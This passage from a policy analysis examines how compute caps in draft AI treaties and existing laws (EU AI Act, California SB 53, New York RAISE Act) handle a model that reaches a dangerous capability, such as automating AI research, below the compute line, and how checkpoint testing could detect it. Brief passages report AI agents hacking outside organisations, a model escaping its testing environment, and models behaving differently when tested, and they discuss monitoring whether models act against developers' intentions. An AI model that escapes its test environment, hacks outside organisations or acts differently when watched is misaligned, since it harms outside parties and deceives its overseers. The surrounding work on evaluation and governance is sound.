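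On one reading, the approved run may continue until the CTB orders a pause. The words "as described in this Agreement" tie the duty to the detailed articles, and the run complies with Article IV. The definitions in Article II support this reading. They leave Articles IV to IX to specify what counts as "dangerous AI activities", and they presume that a developer is aiming at superintelligence only if its work is both unauthorised and over the limits.

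On the opposite reading, a government would breach Article I if it let a run continue after the run unexpectedly produced an automated AI researcher, even though the run had valid approval. Scher and colleagues write that the agreement must prevent superintelligence "from being made accidentally", and they included the wider promise in Article I because it is unclear where the point of no return might be. Such a run is the kind of accident they had in mind.

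The text favours the first reading, but the stated purpose favours the second. The same article also sets a stricter duty that no government may develop superintelligence "by any means", and approval could hardly excuse a breach of it. That duty does not resolve the conflict, because the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity, and the checkpoint in the example may fall far short of that.

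The draft allows inspectors to refuse approval or require changes before training begins, but it does not expressly allow them to withdraw approval afterwards. An inspector who learned of the test result would apparently have to ask the CTB for a pause.

An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That version has the same cap and almost the same pause clause, but a different agency reviews the runs. If that agency does not respond within 30 days or extend the period, the run is approved by default. A developer could therefore hold a valid approval for a run that no official had examined. The later draft prevents this by requiring written approval. Written approval also strengthens the developer's argument that it relied on a considered official decision, which makes an express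 rule on later discoveries more important.

### Aguirre's tiers

Anthony Aguirre's *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025) give capability a formal role below the compute cap but prohibit outright only compute above it. The proposal sorts models by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope and can do things it wasn't specifically trained to do. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

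| Tier | Trigger | Requirement for training | Requirement for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three qualities | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan in advance | Stricter safety case, with requirements such as a kill switch |
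| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibition | Prohibition |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within set limits. The prohibition in RT-4 would last until governments agreed to lift the cap.

A model that can automate AI research is probably strong in all three qualities, which puts it in RT-3. The run in the example uses one two-thousandth of the RT-4 training limit, so it would be legal if a national authority had approved the developer's safety and security plan. If the model were good at AI research and little else, it might not count as general and would then fall into RT-2, where training requires only registration. Miotti would ban human-level AI, whereas Aguirre would license it below the cap.

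The tiers work best if the developer knows before training which one will apply. A run that begins in RT-2 and reaches RT-3 after seven days needs advance approval, which it can no longer obtain. The table of tiers does not cover this change. A regulator could interpret the tiers to mean that the run is unapproved from the moment of the test, and stop it until the authority has reviewed a plan.

Aguirre's proposed liability rules depend even more on compute. Developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems would be liable for harm without proof of fault. Several exemptions would return them to ordinary liability rules, including one for models below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. If that threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the developer in the example could claim the exemption by supplying credible compute figures, regardless of the test result.

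However, Aguirre's method of counting compute is stricter than the MIRI draft's. The total for a distilled model includes the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model it imitates. Under a 10^24 FLOP cap, this method would prohibit a small model trained with 3×10^23 FLOP if its teacher had taken 10^25. Unlike a training cap, the limit on use could make a legally trained model illegal if someone ran it on a large enough scale. That limit is 10^20 FLOP per second, the output of about 100,000 H100 chips at full rated speed. Neither rule would prohibit the run in the example, which has no teacher model and needs only 1,000 chips.

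### Should the purpose of a cap prevail over the number?

Legal history offers only limited support for the argument that, if a compute cap exists to prevent dangerous AI, that purpose should decide any case where the numerical limit gives the wrong result.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* examines rules that use a measurable proxy for what lawmakers care about. Such a rule is underinclusive if it misses conduct its purpose covers, and overinclusive if it catches harmless conduct. The article predicts that a compute threshold will become both soon after it takes effect. Better algorithms make small training runs more dangerous, while cheaper computing brings more ordinary developers above the threshold.

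US export controls on powerful computers became disconnected from their purpose in this way. From 1991, they used millions of theoretical operations per second as a proxy for military usefulness. By the late 1990s, buyers could connect ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

When a statute's wording and purpose diverge, courts often follow the wording. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 imposed royalties on digital recording devices, but its definitions excluded recordings stored on computer drives. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court found that the Act did not cover the player, though it acknowledged that this decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act". Congress aimed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 at physical devices for pirating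 protected works, but the law also prohibited any "technology" designed for that purpose, so courts applied it to software.

The Soviet Union exploited the same kind of gap in a treaty. In 1967 it and the United States agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it was never in orbit under the treaty's terms. The United States responded by extending its early-warning systems. The Soviet Union did not accept a ban covering such missiles until 1979.

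A developer or government with a dangerous model below the cap could make a similar argument from the text. Miotti's draft also has a loophole because it counts only 32-bit operations as FLOP, although developers often train with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. A court reading this literally could find that a very large run had used little "compute". The MIRI draft avoids this by counting all operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

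*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text and require courts to interpret every provision in light of that purpose. Even judges who normally keep to the literal text would then have to consider the purpose. According to the article, there is little evidence on how well such clauses work. International law already partly follows this approach, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to consider a treaty's object and purpose along with the ordinary meaning of its words. Miotti's description of the thresholds as proxies would help a government that wanted to act below the cap. Article I of the MIRI draft would also help, but the words "as described in this Agreement" weaken its support.

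Under a general rule that purpose prevails, a developer above the cap could also argue that the treaty's purpose allowed its run because the model was harmless. Inspectors would then have to assess every large model on its merits, and the cap would lose the simplicity that justifies it. The rule should therefore let evidence of danger stop a run below the cap, but should not let a claim of safety excuse a run above it unless the treaty provides an exception. The separate prohibitions in Miotti's draft already have this effect, as does the MIRI draft if the CTB uses its power to pause.

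Recent papers have not added an explicit priority rule of this kind. Barnett builds on the MIRI design. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* ranks accuracy about risk above ease of verification when governments decide whether to raise a compute limit. It does not say what should happen when a capability appears below the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten define a compute threshold as the amount "above which a violation becomes possible". By that definition, a prohibited model from a smaller run shows that the threshold was too high, but the definition does not settle what should happen to the model.

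A short, workable clause could provide that once a model meets a capability tripwire, neither compliance with a compute limit nor approval of a run authorises further training, and that a model's apparent safety does not excuse a breach of the cap. None of the texts in the table contains both provisions.

| Proposal | Main compute line | Result for the 5×10^23 FLOP run after the test | Main question left open |
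|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes set a threshold for audits; no cap | Pause if the run is above the threshold and the institutes find unacceptable risk | Ambiguous test results |
| Miotti | Cap at 10^24 | Illegal if the model is "highly dangerous" | Who decides, and by what test |
| ControlAI | Licence above 10^25 | Illegal if the ban on AI improving AI applies | Whether ability alone breaks the ban |
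| PauseAI | 10^25 | No deployment; no training without a safety guarantee if developers expected it to exceed GPT-4 | How to stop a run after a surprise |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Possible ceiling of 10^25 | Continues unless regulators lower the ceiling in time | Which tests should change the ceiling |
| MIRI draft | Cap at 10^24 | CTB may order a pause | Meaning of "worrisome"; effect of Article I after approval |
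| Aguirre | Cap at 10^27 | Legal with an approved safety and security plan, if in RT-3 | A run that changes tier during training |

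## How do existing laws treat a capable model below the compute line?

The European Union's AI Act lets a model's capability override its compute figure. The main US state laws on advanced AI do not, because their duties begin only when training passes a compute threshold. None of these laws bans training above a set amount of compute. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, but may keep training. The laws therefore settle only part of the conflict between a compute cap and a prohibited capability, namely how to treat a model that is more capable than its training compute suggests.

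### Capability as the legal test in the EU

The Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models ("providers" in the Act) must evaluate and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

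This presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, where the provider has to show that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. Below that threshold, the Act does not presume that a model is safe, and the capability test still applies. If the developer in the example plans to sell its model in the EU, its budget of 5×10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold, does not keep the model out of the class. The Act uses compute as the filter that Heim and Koessler describe, but not as the legal test.

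The capability test is relative, which makes it a poor way to catch dangerous models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that this level will change over time. Larger models usually reach a capability first, and algorithmic progress later lets models trained with less compute reach it too. If the larger models by then do AI research much better than the checkpoint in the example, the checkpoint may not qualify, even though it is as dangerous as it would have been a year earlier.

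The provider may also have no duty to report what it has found. *Article 52* requires notification within two weeks when a model meets the high-impact condition, which on a plain reading includes a model that meets it through capability alone. But under the Commission's narrower guidelines, until it adopts further criteria, the duty arises only when a model passes 10^25 FLOP or when a provider makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Under the guidelines, the developer in the example could learn on the seventh day that its model can automate AI research and not have to tell the Commission. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

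These rules apply only if the model counts as general-purpose. To decide this, the guidelines use a separate compute figure, 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video. The example run passes that mark, but capability again decides doubtful cases. A model above 10^23 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, while an unusually versatile model still counts even if it used less compute. A system that was excellent at AI research and bad at everything else might therefore fall outside the rules.

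### Designating a model below 10^25 FLOP

The Commission can also designate an individual model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The Act does not weight the criteria, and the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls for an overall assessment. For the 40-billion-parameter checkpoint in the example, some criteria support designation and others weigh against it.

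| Annex XIII criterion | The checkpoint at 3×10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Modest, so weak support |
| Quality or size of the training data | Possible support if unusually good data explains the result |
| Training compute, or its cost, time or energy use | 3 per cent of the presumption figure, so weak support |
| Types of input and output | Text and code, so little either way |
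| Benchmarks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Strong support |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users | None before release |
| Number of registered end-users | None before release |

The Commission could designate the model on the fifth criterion, since the Annex doesn't require a minimum score on the others. But it would still have to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The reach criteria can bring in a less capable model that many people use, but they wouldn't support designating a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has seen.

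The scientific panel has a lower bar for acting. Under *Article 90*, it may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, even if the model does not meet the systemic-risk conditions. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, under the voting rule as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). It must give reasons and identify the provider's point of contact. The Commission may then investigate, after informing a board of member-state representatives, but it does not have to. If the provider has no duty to notify, the panel may have to learn about the model from a leak, a voluntary report or published test results.

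Designation takes effect when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must then wait at least six months to request a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

The 10^25 presumption is rebuttable, but the provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Under the Commission's guidelines, benchmark results or forecasts can help show that a model lacks high-impact capabilities. Safeguards do not count, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. After the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

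### Distilled and modified models

The EU counts less compute for distilled models than Aguirre's proposal does. A provider need not count the compute used to train the teacher model, but it must count the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples. A developer could therefore distil a 10^26 FLOP model into a small one and stay far below the presumption threshold, if generating the teacher's outputs did not take too much compute.

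Another rule may cover some of these models. The guidelines treat everything a provider does after the initial large training run as part of the same model's life cycle. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets this to mean that smaller variants count as general-purpose models if the larger original did. That classification does not carry over to a model that a rival distils from the same original.

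A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, a third is about 1.7×10^23 FLOP, more than thirty times the 5×10^21 FLOP used in the fine-tuning considered earlier. The one-third figure is only an indicator. The underlying standard is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small modification that added a dangerous capability should meet that standard, but the company would have to recognise this itself, because its compute use would be below the one-third figure.

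### Powers over the market and over training

Even after a model is classified, no article expressly gives the Commission the power to stop a training run. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider take steps to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the market. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

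Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern a model's availability on the market, so they do little about a checkpoint on the developer's own servers. A request to reduce a risk could in principle include a pause in training, because the Act does not list the permitted measures. But the Commission can make that request only after a formal evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. The run in the example lasts twelve days, less than the two weeks a provider has to send a notification.

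The Act also may not cover the checkpoint at all. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the law regulates models placed on the EU market and excludes those used before then for research, development or prototyping. However, the guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting when its large training run begins, and they expect providers to assess systemic risk from then on. A provider that foresees passing 10^25 FLOP may have to notify the Commission before training ends. These duties make most sense for a model the provider intends to release, so a developer that decides not to release its model could argue that they never applied.

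That argument weakens if the developer starts using the model. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that used the checkpoint for its own AI research might therefore bring it within the Act. But below 10^25 FLOP, somebody would first have to establish that the model has systemic risk.

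The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days earlier, the evaluation unit reportedly had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

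By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. If the Commission establishes that it does, it will have a stronger case for acting on a dangerous checkpoint before release. But unlike an escaped model, the checkpoint in the example has not affected anyone outside the company.

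### Changing the EU threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold and add benchmarks when technological developments, such as algorithmic improvements, make this necessary. The Commission does so through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted in the law and which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. New benchmarks would matter more than a new compute threshold for a model below the current one, because they could create a duty to notify based on capability.

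That has not been the Commission's priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and dropped the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold but that the Commission had not committed to one. A larger revision of the Act, summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), followed in July. It left Articles 51, 52 and 93 unchanged and kept the threshold at 10^25.

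The EU's compute threshold may also rise over time, whereas a treaty cap would have to fall. Bertuzzi was concerned that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission says an update would serve to continue to "single out the most advanced models", which suggests a higher threshold as training runs grow.

### Compute as the condition in California and New York

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a compute-based AI bill, SB 1047, objecting that small models can be dangerous too. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train, along with some large modifications of them. Before training a covered model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down fully, including during training. Newsom warned in his veto message that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous"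 than the ones the bill targeted, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model by training compute alone and keeps the 10^26 threshold. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to an earlier model. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 has no equivalent of EU designation, so the run in the example, at one two-hundredth of the threshold, does not produce a frontier model whatever the test shows. The law also has no separate rule for distilled models.

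This gap is easier to defend in SB 53 than it would have been in SB 1047. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report, so a model below the line escapes scrutiny but gains no official approval. The gap still widens with time. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed tenfold each year, which is Ho's best guess, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 5×10^23 after 2.3 years. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature has to make any change.

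The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of them at a cost above $5 million. Because the distillation rule depends on where a capability came from, it catches some small models that a FLOP count alone would miss. The $5 million floor removes much of that benefit. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, $5 million buys about 7×10^24 FLOP, and the whole run in the example would cost about $350,000, well below the floor. The rule would not cover a model of that size trained from scratch.

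The same version prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This limit was based on capability, but it applied only to models that met the compute or distillation test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

### What a treaty could borrow

Designation is the most useful of these devices because it lets an authority lawfully act against one model below the compute line without changing the line for everyone. A treaty would need to change the standard for designation. The new standard should name dangerous capabilities in absolute terms, because one based on comparison with the most advanced models no longer covers a dangerous capability once it becomes common. It should not depend on the number of users. Designation would also have to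 apply to unreleased checkpoints and stop further training immediately.

Inside the licensed band, the treaty could presume that a model trained above some figure, such as 10^23 FLOP, needs full testing unless the developer proves otherwise. A capability finding would still count below that figure. Developers should be able to rebut the presumption, but a claim of safety should not exempt them from the cap. The EU's rule that duties continue during a challenge is worth copying for pause orders. Without it, a developer could finish the remaining five days of training while its appeal was pending.

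The scientific panel's alert could carry over with little change, as long as inspectors and company staff could send the panel evidence. New York's distillation clause could also carry over, without its minimum-cost requirement.

Delegated amendment is harder to transfer. The Commission can change a threshold by itself because the EU's member states have already accepted common legislation and a court that can enforce it. The United States and China have accepted nothing comparable, and either might refuse to let an international body alter a limit that binds its own companies. Withdrawal and recall would be even less useful, because they assume that a model is offered on a market and that a regulator can close that market to it, whereas a government that trains a model for its own use doesn't need a market.

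## Can a dangerous capability be detected before a permitted run is finished?

Testers can catch a dangerous capability during a run if they test checkpoints often enough and have deep access to the model, but current tests often leave doubt about whether the model has the capability. A treaty can set when testing happens, which limits how long a dangerous model trains unnoticed. Any rule for halting a run still has to account for false alarms and for dangerous capabilities that the tests miss.

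### How testers examine an unfinished model

To test a model during training, the developer saves a checkpoint and testers run it on tasks related to the dangerous capability. If that capability is AI research, they might ask the model to speed up a training program or reproduce a published experiment. They then compare its score with a limit set in advance.

A raw checkpoint usually does badly on tests because a language model that has had only initial training mostly continues text, and it may not follow instructions or use tools. Testers therefore have to give it some post-training before its score means much. They also connect it to software that lets it run code and keep notes, and they undo any training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can hide an ability that someone else could bring out. They try different prompts too, since a model that fails when asked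 for a finished solution may succeed when told to plan first, try ten approaches and check each one. Researchers call this work elicitation.

A test score is therefore a minimum estimate of what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, surveyed the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Seven of them commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities. OpenAI, one of the seven, regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

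Even these companies may not run the strongest tests. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that developers mostly don't test versions specially trained for a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon. Only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and there was little evidence that it had run them.

Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for company policies, testers may conclude that a task is beyond a model only if it still fails after the kind of effort that a malicious actor with the model's full parameters and code might make. That effort could include fine-tuning the model on harmful tasks or having several copies work together.

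Testers who can only send the model questions cannot meet this standard. Testers need the ability to fine-tune the checkpoint, enough chips to run it on long tasks, and training records to confirm that it comes from the run they are inspecting. This fine-tuning is usually too small to need approval under the MIRI draft, but it might produce a model more dangerous than anything the developer meant to build, so the testers' copy would need at least as much protection as the original.

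### Why forecasts cannot replace tests

Testing matters partly because developers cannot reliably predict when a capability will appear. Scaling laws predict only training loss, a model's average error over billions of predictions, which changes smoothly as compute grows. A specific ability may affect only a tiny share of those predictions, so a model can gain it with little visible change in the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that training objectives capture only part of what developers want from a model, and concludes that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge.

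Long tasks make forecasting harder. Suppose a research task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish the task about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9^50). At 95 per cent per step it will succeed 8 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 61 per cent of the time, so steady progress on the steps looks like a sudden jump on the whole task. A tester who gave a model that is 90 per cent reliable per step 100 attempts at the task would probably see no successes.

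Testers can get some warning by scoring the individual steps of a task. In its template, METR asks developers to work out how scores on dangerous-capability tests change with training compute and elicitation effort. This approach assumes that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before the capability itself, an assumption that *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) finds in many safety arguments. The assumption is reasonable for tasks that people know how to break into steps, but much weaker for an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

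### How far a run can go between tests

If testers examine a checkpoint each time training compute doubles, a model can cross the tripwire just after one test, and the run's total compute can nearly double before the next. More generally, if testers examine a checkpoint at every r-fold increase, the run can reach almost r times the compute it had used at the crossing before the next test.

In the example, the test on day seven came at 3×10^23 FLOP. If the previous test was at 1.5×10^23, the model may have crossed the tripwire in the middle of day four and trained for another three and a half days.

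Company policies allow wider gaps between evaluations. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey specify when evaluations take place. Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The South Korean company Naver aimed to test every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Magic, which develops coding models, checked a model's score on a coding benchmark only at the end of a training run. A score above 50 per cent would trigger its full programme of dangerous-capability tests.

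These intervals would be too long for a run under a treaty cap. With a fourfold interval, the next test after one at 1.25×10^23 FLOP, on the third day of the example, would come at 5×10^23, when the run is over. Intervals of three or six months could miss a twelve-day run. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies define their test points by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things, but a treaty would have to specify compute for short runs.

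Training that continues during a test adds to the overshoot. In the example, the run would use another 9×10^22 FLOP during a two-day test before anyone has the result. Stopping the chips during the test avoids this, and would cost about $29,000 a day at the prices used earlier. But a thorough evaluation can take far longer than two days. Under METR's template, a developer has up to four weeks from the start of an evaluation, more than twice the length of the whole run, to confirm that its security matches the model's capabilities before it must halt development.

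Frequent testing also achieves little if the tests are weak. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this with a danger scale from 0 to 10 and a tripwire at 5. Tests detect danger at a rate k for each unit of the scale, so the chance that they have still missed a model d units above the tripwire is

chance of a missed crossing = e^(−k × d)

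With k = 0.5, there is about an 8 per cent chance that testers have not noticed a model crossing the tripwire by the time it reaches 10. If they do notice, the model is on average about 1.5 units past the tripwire by then. Quadrupling the detection rate cuts that average to 0.5 units and makes a miss very unlikely.

Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators lack the resources to write harder tests, so the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 10 per cent with the stronger tests and 40 per cent with the weaker ones. These numbers are illustrative, but a treaty could easily make the mistake of testing only for abilities close to the tripwire, which would leave no better tests to catch a model that the first ones missed.

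### False alarms and automatic halts

Bova and colleagues assume that tests never raise a false alarm. When dangerous models are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

Suppose inspectors test 200 licensed runs once each, and two of the runs have really crossed the tripwire. The test detects 80 per cent of true crossings (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless runs. All of these numbers are assumptions. On average, the results would be:

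| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that crossed the tripwire | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Harmless runs | 9.9 | 188.1 | 198 |
| Total | 11.5 | 188.5 | 200 |

About one alarm in seven is real. If the treaty permanently ended a run after every alarm, it would stop about ten harmless projects and fewer than two dangerous ones, and it would still miss 0.4 crossings on average.

An automatic pause is much easier to defend. If each flagged run resembled the example, pausing all ten harmless runs for a week would cost about $2 million in idle chips, which is small for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe. An automatic pause also removes the temptation to explain an alarm away. Bova and colleagues list this temptation among the barriers to effective testing and note that it is common when developers face a tight deadline. Here, someone who dismissed every alarm would be right six times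 out of seven, but a single real crossing would make the habit disastrous.

Inspectors could use the pause to run a second test and act only if the run fails both. If the second test were equally good and made independent errors, about 1.3 true alarms and 0.5 false ones would remain, but missed crossings would rise from 0.4 to 0.7.

Luca Righetti points out that most capability tests are easier than causing real harm. Failing a test is therefore better evidence that a model is safe than passing is that it is dangerous, provided the testers have tried hard enough to make the model succeed.

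Easy tests are therefore more useful for clearing runs than for judging them dangerous. Suppose an easy first test flags 99 per cent of true crossings and 30 per cent of harmless runs. It would clear about 139 of the 200 runs and miss only 0.02 crossings on average. Inspectors could then study the other 61 runs closely. The Emirati company G42 already uses a rough screen of this kind. It presumes that one of its models is under the danger threshold if the model scores below another company's model that evaluators have found to be under it.

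*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with a safety margin because measurements are uncertain. A margin catches more true crossings but also raises more false alarms, so it suits the first test better than the final decision.

Testing more often also creates more false alarms. For the table below, we assume that inspectors begin testing a run after it passes 10^22 FLOP and that the run stops at 5×10^23 FLOP. We also assume that each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, independent of the other tests.

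| Test after each | Greatest overshoot in compute | Tests during the run | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% increase | 10% | 41 | 88% |
| 25% increase | 25% | 17 | 58% |
| Doubling | Almost 100% | 5 | 23% |
| Fourfold increase | Almost 300% | 2 | 10% |

A flawed test tends to misjudge the same model in the same way each time, so the chance of at least one false alarm across repeated tests would be lower than if the errors were independent. Inspectors could also run quick automated tests at short intervals and thorough ones only when scores rise sharply.

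As algorithms improved, more runs would cross the tripwire and a larger share of alarms would be real. If 20 of the 200 runs had crossed it instead of two, the original test would produce 16 true alarms and nine false ones, so almost two-thirds of alarms would be real. It would also miss four dangerous models.

### When tests leave doubt

Evaluations seldom produce a clear yes or no. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies could not rule out in 2025 that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes such safeguards as a precaution when evidence is incomplete. Anthropic's version, ASL-3, includes stronger protection against theft and restrictions aimed at misuse for weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI has similar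 measures for models it classes as having "High capability".

A treaty tripwire would have caught models like these if it applied whenever testers could not rule out the ability, but probably not if it required proof. METR's template takes the cautious approach and calls for a halt if developers cannot rule out a hazardous capability and have not yet put the necessary protections in place.

A more recent evaluation shows how limited the evidence can be. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small pre-launch trial of Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection. Novices tried to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection found Beam slightly safer. The trial covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work, and Reflection treats it as only one piece of evidence about biological risk. The comparison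 mainly helps in deciding whether releasing Beam would add to existing risk. A treaty inspector would instead need to know whether the model exceeded a fixed limit, and Beam could be slightly safer than Kimi K3 while both exceeded it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the weak link between test results and behaviour in real use. In one study it cites, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. That study concerns reliability, and tests of dangerous abilities could predict real harm better or worse than those benchmarks predicted errors. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

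### What outside assessors could see in late 2026

The safety organisation Apollo Research notes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Such a test would come too late for a tripwire meant to stop training, and the developer in the example might never release the model.

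Access improved in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, who use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish.

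METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later. It concerns how far AI is speeding up AI research at the company, which is close to the tripwire in the example. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Treaty inspectors could have the same difficulty interpreting evidence even with full access, and they would have less time to resolve it in a twelve-day run.

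OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was bringing in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), give assessors access to checkpoints, source code and training data where their work requires it. METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company.

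This access is much closer to what a tripwire requires, because assessors can examine a model while it is still changing. But OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, including whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether monitoring would reveal it. An inspector enforcing a tripwire would need the same access to find out what the model can do.

Critics also told NPR that the access was too narrow. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors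 could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

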